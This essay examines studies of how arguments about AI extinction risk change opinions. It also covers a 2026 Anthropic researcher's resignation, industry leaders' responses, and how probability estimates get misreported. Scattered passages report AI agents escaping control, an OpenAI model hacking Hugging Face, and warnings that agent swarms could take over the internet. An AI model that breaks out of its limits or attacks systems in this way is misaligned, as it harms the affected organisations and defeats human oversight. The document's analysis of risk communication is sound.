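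| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups arrived with similar estimates, but the newcomers left more worried than the people who knew the subject best.

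Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase, 0.80, among those who had heard only a little. Agreement with the 2023 sentence was already at 93 percent and rose only to 96, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

### What else could explain the rise

Chance is unlikely to explain the newcomers' shift. All nine who changed their estimates raised them, which would happen once in 512 times if each were equally likely to move either way. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from an hour in a room with a confident speaker and a sympathetic crowd. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous. The matched group was only about half the audience, and anybody who got bored and left early would be missing from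 it. Nobody surveyed the audience again later.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk advertised with the claim that the scramble to create superhuman AI had "put us on the path to extinction" (Harvard, 2026). Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls that used the same sentence, 70 percent of American voters agreed, and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates. The talk might have changed more minds in a more sceptical audience, where fewer people would have agreed already, or it might have annoyed them.

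Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and he leads an institute that wants governments to halt frontier development. Kestin and Soares discuss the self-selected audience and the social pressure, but they don't list his dual role as advocate and researcher among the study's limitations. To their credit, they report in the paper's opening summary that the experts moved away from his view.

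The 70 percent figure is also easy to misquote. It is a probability conditional on nobody intervening, so someone who expects governments to step in could choose the 60–80 percent range and still think catastrophe unlikely overall. It covers disempowerment as well as death. Its condition also differs from the book's, because companies could proceed unimpeded and still fail to build superintelligence, or build it with much better methods than today's. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, but their version did not ask them to assume that nobody would intervene.

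### Why the experts did not move up

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about human data. If so, the newcomers' rise would be partly due to their lack of knowledge. But the evidence for this comes from only two people, and if each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time.

The other eight experts gave the same answer twice. Their opinions may have been fixed, or they may have already weighed the arguments and had no reason to change their estimates on hearing them again. The larger group who had heard "a great deal" fits the second explanation. Three-quarters of them kept the same answer, but seven of the eight who changed raised their estimates. The survey therefore gives decent evidence that people familiar with the arguments change their answers less, and hardly any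 that experts change theirs in the opposite direction.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to change the views of a different kind of expert. The 111 participants were mostly academics who work on machine learning. Field randomly gave each of them one of four short readings: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that left out existential risk. Concern rose slightly but not significantly, and the four readings had similar effects. Field took this as a sign that the participants' worldviews were settled. But only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

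Many of these experts would have counted as newcomers at Harvard. Instrumental convergence is one of the two ideas that *AGI Ruin* takes for granted, but 63 percent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Their views still did not change as the Harvard newcomers' did. Perhaps a career in AI makes people harder to persuade, or perhaps five minutes of reading is less persuasive than an hour with a speaker.

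### Arguments and counterarguments

Larger polls found smaller effects. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace's group showed Americans one of eleven short texts and asked for their probability of doom before and after. The group called the poll "small and scrappy". In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average increase was about 1.3 percent.

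An earlier round had the opposite result. 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, probably because AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. The Harvard talk had something similar, as Soares answered Kestin's objections, and this may be why estimates still rose after a two-sided conversation.

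Soares had no opponent, but Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark faced two in a public debate in Canada in June 2023. They argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun of Meta and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records that support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. The three-point drop could easily be noise, but there is no sign of the increase that Soares got, even though 92 percent of the audience had said they were open to changing their minds.

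In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about a new kind of agent with its own goals, the book's subject, raised estimates less. If this result holds up, the public finds the specialists' central worry less persuasive than several that specialists consider secondary.

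### Messengers, formats and real incidents

The argument from expert opinion did worst with AI Impacts' participants, although the 2023 statement and its long list of signatories relied on it. This is possibly because the text gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe. Participants started from an average of 24 percent, so they may have found the experts reassuring.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI. In July the script included warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping and hacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. This worked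 much better with both groups.

Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001*. The finding is still plausible, because an incident gives people evidence beyond the speaker's word.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the danger, regularly asks 300 Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI without prompting was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent a year later, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey, in 2026. The group calls the method rough and doesn't find the 34 percent very meaningful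 alone. But the share rose by only 3 points in the year of the extinction statement, which is within the margin of error, and by 10 points in the year when AI agents escaped. The group suspects that faster AI progress, the summer's incidents and the press coverage of them caused the recent jump.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory also tested Yudkowsky's TIME article, one of seven news items that it showed to separate groups of 50 Americans. Among the article's readers, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction this century rose by 11 points, more than for any other item. Forum members had feared that the article would alienate people, and lilly had been able to test this on only four friends. The readers in this survey moved towards Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but their estimates don't measure what they thought of airstrikes.

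Another TIME article about uncontrollable AI raised estimates by only about 4 points, so the magazine's reputation can't explain the whole effect. The group found that longer items and those from outlets people trusted tended to work better, but the items also differed in their authors and arguments, and there was no control group.

In an earlier round with 500 American and Dutch participants, the Existential Risk Observatory found that average estimates rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and that videos had more effect than articles. A CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking was especially effective, which one reader attributed to his reputation. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had no unusual effect, and that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks very smoothly. It would take an experiment that changes only the messenger to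 tell which reader is right.

Better evidence supports conversation as a format, though it comes from other political subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that one chatbot was 41 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a fixed written message, and another was 52 percent more persuasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism had preferred conversation because it thought ideas would be conveyed more accurately that way. Conversation may also be more persuasive whether or not the idea is right.

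### Persuading people to act

Convincing people that doom is more likely may not be the best way for campaigners to get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

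This gives some support to Sherman's advice to approach the subject by "side roads". But the method forces people to choose between messages, so a message can finish last and still persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, attribute extinction's poor showing partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth. Both are established ideas in psychology, but the poll did not test whether either caused the result.

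The focus groups also give reason to doubt how much extinction matters to the policy debate. Participants in Engagious' first round supported six measures, including government testing and an off switch for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But none of the six was a ban on superintelligence, and it is hard to see why anyone would support a permanent worldwide ban without believing something like the book's argument.

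### Whether the effect lasts

The Harvard survey measured opinions within minutes of the event, and studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest that much of such an effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of a chatbot conversation's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper decline. When the researchers contacted participants again, the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect, and the effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

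If the average rise of about six points at Harvard faded at the slower of the rates found in these two studies, two or three points would remain after a month. Some attendees presumably bought the book or kept talking about it, which could slow the decline, while reading a good counterargument could speed it up.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this complaint with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They are the best experiments on any of these questions. Each participant saw either no headlines or five on a single topic (extinction, present harms or AI's benefits). Hoes and Gilardi published their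 hypotheses in advance and used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. One result from the second experiment supported the critics' view: people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have a slightly smaller impact. But the effect was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests and disappeared in the larger third experiment.

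That is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't show what happens in a legislature, where time is limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the political version of the complaint largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Attention to both issues could grow even if attention to one grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

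### Being persuaded and understanding why

The Harvard survey doesn't show whether people raised their estimates of doom because they followed the argument or because a clever speaker seemed sure. Kestin and Soares think that greater confidence alongside higher estimates suggests "a sense of greater clarity". They may be right, but people also feel clearer after hearing one side of a dispute told well. The newcomers gained the most confidence, and they were the least able to judge whether Kestin had raised the best objections or Soares had answered them.

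None of these surveys tested whether people could explain the argument that had changed their minds. AI Impacts came closest by asking participants "Do you understand this argument?" It made its data public but did not discuss the answers in its write-up, and people often think they understand things they don't. The poll's other results are not encouraging. As a control, AI Impacts told some participants that AI might threaten humanity, then gave them only an argument that AI could contribute a lot to music. Participants rated this text the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

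Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement. Some thought other problems were more urgent, which is a reasonable objection to a statement about priorities. But about 5 percent said AI could not do harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. The forum argument does not depend on sentience, so people who cited it were rejecting a different argument. Some people who agreed with the statement may have misunderstood the argument in the same way, but nobody asks supporters to explain their answers.

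Organizers of an event like the one at Harvard could add a test to the second survey without much difficulty. They could ask listeners whether the argument requires an AI to be conscious or to hate people, why a system might behave well in training and badly afterwards, and what was the best objection they had heard. If the newcomers who moved up answered well, the case that they had learned something would be much stronger.

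## A researcher's resignation, and the charge of saying different things in different places

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X, writing that senior people in his industry hide from reporters how frightened they are. Campaigners face the opposite accusation, that they sound surer of disaster in public than they do among colleagues. Either charge could be true of only some people, so each has to be checked against what particular people said.

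### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him at length. He said that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that executives and senior researchers would "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, where he heard them. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped them but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

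He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure these researchers were under, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he did not call it fake. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. ABC News (2026) wrongly called him a former safety researcher in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*. He is a useful witness to how his colleagues talked but has no special authority on how hard alignment is.

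Some critics said the companies were hyping the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with everyone's lives is unlikely to raise its share price. Hype also explains some of the warnings better than others. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A company in that position might like people to think its product is immensely powerful, but few investors want to hear that nobody knows how to control it.

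By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) compared this with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning. paddo attributed the difference to the replies, because this time people still working at the companies agreed. Coxon thought the timing was right. He posted less than two months after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and 18 minutes after the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. Any of these could have contributed to the post's reach. Yudkowsky wished a "Happy Coxon Day to all who will one day celebrate it", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

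### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

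He added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. TheWrap included this qualification, but it is missing from VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, so many readers could have taken him to mean the chatbot they were already using.

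The deadline also changed as the story spread. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, but Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years. VandeHei and Allen began with a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and paddo's summary applied that deadline to Hubinger's 10 percent. Someone could easily give a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 3 percent chance by 2030. Hubinger agreed that people at the companies thought it could happen by 2030, but he didn't give a probability for that date.

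Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check easily, also replied. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks blamed continued development on commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible companies would otherwise win.

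None of this shows where a figure like 10 percent comes from. A Talking Points Memo columnist, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, compared the exchange of personal probabilities to a late-night dormitory argument and complained that most of the worried insiders know little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe starting. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Hubinger's estimate is strong evidence of what the head of alignment science at a leading company believes, but much weaker evidence of the size of the risk. He is in a position to know whether there is a plan, however, so an outsider can take seriously his statement that there is none without accepting his number.

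### How the company leaders responded

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*

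Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo objected that Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis but "prescribed the opposite", since Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei had written in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training. This objection goes too far. The Free Press Journal quoted Coxon as being optimistic about agreements between American companies and saying that a ban might be necessary to prevent a global race. Coxon told ABC News that Amodei's proposal was "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

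Amodei was less careful about what Coxon had said. On CNN he claimed that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company when he left, and "wasn't calling out us". But Coxon wrote in his opening post that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He also wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, and he had found its safety efforts sincere, according to a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview (Reporter.gr, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). So Amodei was right that Coxon thought better of Anthropic than of OpenAI, but wrong that Coxon wasn't criticizing Anthropic.

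paddo also counted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who confirmed Coxon's account. Pachocki had written that the time "calls for extreme caution", but CBS News dates this to earlier in the month, apparently before Coxon resigned. It therefore can't be a response to him. If anything it counts slightly against him, because here was a very senior researcher expressing alarm in public without any prompting.

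### Whether researchers are more alarmed in private

Coxon was repeating an old complaint. In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI had objected to other organisations' watered-down public messages. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, had put it more harshly in an October 2023 LessWrong post titled *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that some people in AI safety privately wanted the race to build AGI to stop but publicly supported milder measures for fear of losing credibility, and that this was dishonest even when they meant well.

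Leahy and Alfour also thought that saying different things in different places made coordination harder. Suppose a minister consults eleven researchers. Ten recommend more testing and one recommends a halt. The minister will probably dismiss the eleventh as a crank, even if six of the others privately want a halt too. Each of the six may have had good reasons to be tactful, but together they have misled the minister about what researchers think. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement showed how many experts were worried about extinction, but not how many wanted a halt.

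Tact can be useful, since a researcher who has ten minutes with a minister may do more good by explaining a workable testing law than by first warning about the end of the world. People also support policies that are not their first choice. In a forum post that same month, Paul Christiano wrote that a long, enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk significantly further if the world were united on minimising it, but he supported more modest company commitments because it was not. He stated both views in the post, and would have been misleading people only if he had let them think the commitments were enough.

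An answer to a direct question is a better test of honesty than a speech. Nobody can list every fear in a short interview, and someone who is asked about jobs and doesn't mention extinction hasn't lied. But if a reporter asks how dangerous the technology is, politeness doesn't excuse an answer much milder than what the speaker believes.

By this standard, Coxon's charge is hard to assess. He named no executive and didn't compare anyone's press statement with what that person had told him. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at the companies were afraid, but not that they had hidden it. VandeHei and Allen offer some separate support, reporting that dozens of people inside these companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" for months. But private talk isn't necessarily more sincere. Coxon himself told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside Anthropic,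 and colleagues who share a worry can make one another more worried.

The companies' leaders had also said a good deal in public already. Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development. Hubinger had argued on LessWrong in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that current models were fairly well aligned and that the hard part was still to come. Newspaper readers were shocked when he told the general public something close to this ten months later. In cases like his, the information was already public, but hardly anyone outside the field knew where to find it.

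Amodei is the best-documented case of a change in emphasis. In February 2026 he gave Dwarkesh Patel a long interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thought it played down existential risk and contained essentially no talk about alignment. By September, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei was warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

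That looks like support for Coxon from the head of the company he had just left, but the February interview doesn't show that Amodei was concealing what he believed. Amodei had mentioned existential risk in February, and Patel's questions were mostly about capabilities and economics. The summer's break-outs, which came between the two interviews, also gave anybody a reason to be more worried. The February interview does show that a listener could spend hours with the head of a leading AI company and hear almost nothing about its hardest safety problem.

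### A 90 percent chance and a 36 percent chance

Much of the apparent inconsistency in this debate comes from people answering different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 percent chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence within the next decade, and a 40 percent chance that somebody will. The risk by that route is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. The researcher can say "90 percent" on a podcast and "36 percent" on a forum without contradiction. A newspaper that prints only one figure will make the researcher sound either nearly certain of extinction or fairly hopeful.

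The 36 percent also differs slightly from the overall probability of extinction from AI, because it leaves out extinction caused by weaker AI or by a superintelligence built later. If the researcher gives these a 5 percent chance in the cases where nobody builds superintelligence this decade, they add 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points, for a total of 39 percent.

The two numbers also respond to different events:

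| What happens | Extinction if built | Chance of its being built | Risk by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| A treaty makes building it less likely | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Alignment research halves the danger | 45% | 40% | 18% |

A researcher whose overall figure falls from 36 to 9 percent after a treaty is no less afraid of superintelligence than before, but someone who saw only those two numbers could easily report that the researcher had changed sides.

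Hubinger put no condition on his figure, so it is an overall probability. If he thinks there is an even chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and that nearly all the danger comes from that, then his estimate of the risk if it is built must be above 20 percent. If he thinks superintelligence is almost certain by then, that estimate could be only a little above 10 percent. He doesn't say in his post how likely he thinks superintelligence is within ten years. He is clearly less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, but comparing his 10 percent with the book's title doesn't show by how much.

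Amodei raised this problem himself when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for a percentage. According to the near-transcript in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, and that there was some chance of things going wrong, though "not all that high". He now preferred to talk about paths. He said the risk is very low if the industry takes the right ones, but could be higher than 10 percent if it takes the wrong ones.

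This is a sensible way to think, because people's choices affect the outcome and a single number makes it sound like chance. But Amodei didn't say how likely he thinks the industry is to take the wrong path, and viewers need that to know how worried he is. If the risk were 2 percent on the right path and 30 percent on the wrong one, a 29 percent chance of taking the wrong path would make the overall risk about 10 percent, while a 79 percent chance would make it about 24 percent. Viewers had particular reason to want his estimate because he told Cooper that the later steps of his plan would be harder than the first and might not succeed.

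Christiano had shown a better way to handle several numbers in April 2023. In his own interview on Bankless, he said there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and something like a 50 percent chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level. Three days later he posted *My views on "doom"* on LessWrong. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time.

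His 46 percent includes futures in which most people survive, so it doesn't conflict with the 20 percent. He also warned that his numbers were unstable and might differ somewhat on another day. Anyone who saw only "50 percent" in a headline would have thought he considered extinction more than twice as likely as he did, even if the headline copied the number correctly.

### Whether advocates are more certain in public

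Yudkowsky's dated statements give very little support to the charge of public exaggeration. On 1 April 2022 he posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, in which he described survival as "unattainable" and proposed that people aim to fail with more dignity. Some readers took the post as a joke because of its date, but *AGI Ruin*, which he published two months later, was about as pessimistic. He expressed no more certainty of disaster in his Bankless interview in February 2023 or his TIME op-ed that March, and he qualified the op-ed's prediction with "most likely".

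Yudkowsky was at least as bleak on LessWrong as he was when addressing a mass audience, which suggests he wasn't exaggerating for the public. When he moved, he left behind the forum's disagreement with him, including Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*.

Soares is a more complicated case. In November 2021 he posted comments on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Soares put it at 77 percent or more. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At first glance, he had given specialists a figure of 77 percent and the public a figure of 100 percent.

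But the 2021 figure had a deadline and allowed for the chance that nobody would build such a system by then, while the title begins with "if" and sets no deadline. His conditional figure in 2021 must have been higher than 77 percent, perhaps much higher. He had also since seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and another four years of limited progress in alignment, which could have made him more pessimistic. The two statements address different questions in different years, so they are poor evidence that he says one thing to colleagues and another to customers.

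The book is more directly comparable with what he wrote in 2026, when he softened its prediction of everyone's death to "the most likely outcome" under nearly the same condition. He may have become a little less sure, or he may always have meant "most likely" and preferred a stronger sentence for the book. The wording doesn't show which, but the difference matters to readers because someone who thinks extinction is certain should reject any plan to build superintelligence with present methods, while someone who thinks it merely likely could, in principle, consider such a plan if the alternative were bad enough.

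The stronger version of the complaint is about the book's argument. Max Harms of MIRI conceded on LessWrong that the book doesn't establish the certainty in its title. But Harms didn't write the book, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky privately shares his caution. An author can sincerely claim more than the argument supports, and calling that dishonesty would make the actual problem, overconfidence, harder to notice.

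To show a contradiction, a critic would need two conflicting statements by one person, made at about the same time, about the same outcome, deadline and condition. The closest example is within the TIME article, where Yudkowsky had dropped his "most likely" by the end. If the question is the same but months or years have passed, the person may have changed their mind, as MIRI did about whether governments might agree to a worldwide halt. That is fine, but an advocate who has told millions of people the old view should try to tell them the new one. If the question has changed, as it had with Christiano's percentages, the speaker should briefly explain which question they are answering.

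Those words often fit in a headline. "If built" is two words, and "within ten years" is three. Reporters will still drop them, but speakers who never say them can't fairly blame reporters for leaving them out.

### The hope of building it later

Critics also accuse some advocates of playing down what they hope will happen after a ban. Many people who hear a call to prohibit superintelligence will assume that its supporters never want it built, but MIRI's leaders have said otherwise. In October 2022 Soares, who was then running the institute, posted a forum essay called *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He thought that never building superintelligence would waste most of the potential value of humanity's future, but he opposed building it before people knew how to make it safe.

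This is consistent with what he and Yudkowsky have said about the danger, since a person can look forward to the benefits of AI and still oppose building it before it is safe. It is also evidence against the suspicion that they are simply hostile to technology, because few people have hoped for more from AI than MIRI's founders did when they set out to build it in 2000.

The advocates haven't hidden their hope that superintelligence will eventually be built, either. The book suggests using the time a ban provides to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, which would have little point if nobody ever meant to build superintelligence. But the book's readers have to infer this, while the forum essay said it in the title. The TIME op-ed said little about what might follow a moratorium, which is a reasonable choice of emphasis for a short article about an emergency. It would become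 misleading if an advocate dodged a direct question about whether they wanted superintelligence never to exist.

The omission matters most to allies. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets conditions for lifting its ban, while Sanders and Casar's bill would make the ban permanent. A voter who thinks machines should never surpass people, whether for religious reasons or to protect human work and dignity, can support either one alongside a MIRI researcher who wants to wait for better science. If alignment researchers ever learned how to build superintelligence safely, the voter would want to keep the ban and the researcher would want to lift it.

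## How errors were corrected in each case

On the forums, objections appear on the same page as the claims they dispute. The seven public versions mostly lacked this feature, so people who found mistakes usually had to publish corrections elsewhere and hope the right readers saw them.

### How a forum thread corrects a post

Anyone with an account can reply beneath a post, and other readers vote the replies up or down, which affects how prominently they appear. Some members' votes count for more. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum reported that their ordinary vote was worth 2 points and their strong vote 6, while a near-newcomer's were worth 1 and 2. Since 2022, both that forum and LessWrong have also let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. These votes don't affect the commenter's score, known as karma, so readers can reward a useful objection that they think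 is wrong. One member who welcomed the change wanted a way to search for such comments, citing one by Barnett and one by Christiano that they disagreed with but had found very helpful.

Authors can also edit what they wrote, as Pope did when Yudkowsky told him he had misunderstood the point about self-improvement. A commenter on MIRI's communications plan retracted a whole comment, which had contrasted today's neural networks with the self-improving "seed AI" of MIRI's early writing, because its account of the history might be inaccurate. The text stayed on the page with the reason beneath it.

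LessWrong members sometimes return to old posts. More than a year and a half after Yudkowsky's TIME article, one member reviewed it as a milestone in MIRI's turn from research to policy. The reviewer quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky told people who favoured policy to try banning gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) first. Yudkowsky replied that the reviewer seemed "confused about my exact past position", and said he had been arguing only against people who thought policy would mean no doom at all. The reviewer reread the thread and found that the person Yudkowsky had been answering gave serious policy work a better than 50 percent chance, which falls well short of claiming there would be no doom.

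Few podcast listeners could have checked a speaker's old remark so easily. Even so, neither of them noticed the reviewer's smaller mistake of dating the comment to April 2021, a year before the post it appeared under was published.

### The moderators' note

When a member reposted the TIME article on LessWrong, the site's moderators added a note about what readers could discuss beneath it. They wanted to treat some questions as "reasonably settled" so that members wouldn't have to reargue them every time. Readers could dispute whether a high risk of catastrophe justified this policy, but those who doubted the basics of AI risk were to use a separate open thread. The moderators considered objections to Yudkowsky's level of confidence "somewhat on the fence" and preferred critics to give their own estimate and respond to the common arguments for a higher one. They were less strict about posts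 linking to his podcast interviews, which they considered introductory.

This has an obvious purpose, and one commenter thought that a community forced to keep re-arguing the same thing would "atrophy and die". But Yudkowsky had written the article for people who knew none of the basics. Any who followed it to LessWrong found that their most natural questions were supposed to go elsewhere. They also had particular reason to question his confidence, because he had left out so much of the argument for it.

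One member worried that others would now take disagreement with Yudkowsky as a sign of not having read the Sequences, his long series of essays setting out his way of thinking. This member was sure they had understood his account of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and thought it was wrong. Another member replied that it depends on the claim, since some of the Sequences consists of theorems, which are not a matter of opinion. Other parts are false, the second member said, and agreeing with those might be better evidence of misunderstanding.

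The worry had some basis. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated AI, and forum members discussed the exchange under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. One admirer of Pinker's books was "surprised and saddened" that he showed no familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Another thought he might not have read about it. They had a point, because Pinker had described his opponents as imagining a machine with an "alpha-male lust for domination", and the forum argument doesn't depend on such a lust. But even if Pinker didn't know that argument, this doesn't refute his other arguments.

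When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter similarly replied that Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated their demand for empirical evidence when he wrote the Sequences. A critic can learn from such a reply that an answer exists, but not whether it is good.

LessWrong was still open to sceptics. A commenter under the moderators' note pointed out that a link to an anti-doom article had earned a reasonably high score, and said this was because its author had addressed the best opposing arguments. That standard is fair for a specialist forum but would be hard for a magazine reader to meet.

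### Whether votes track accuracy

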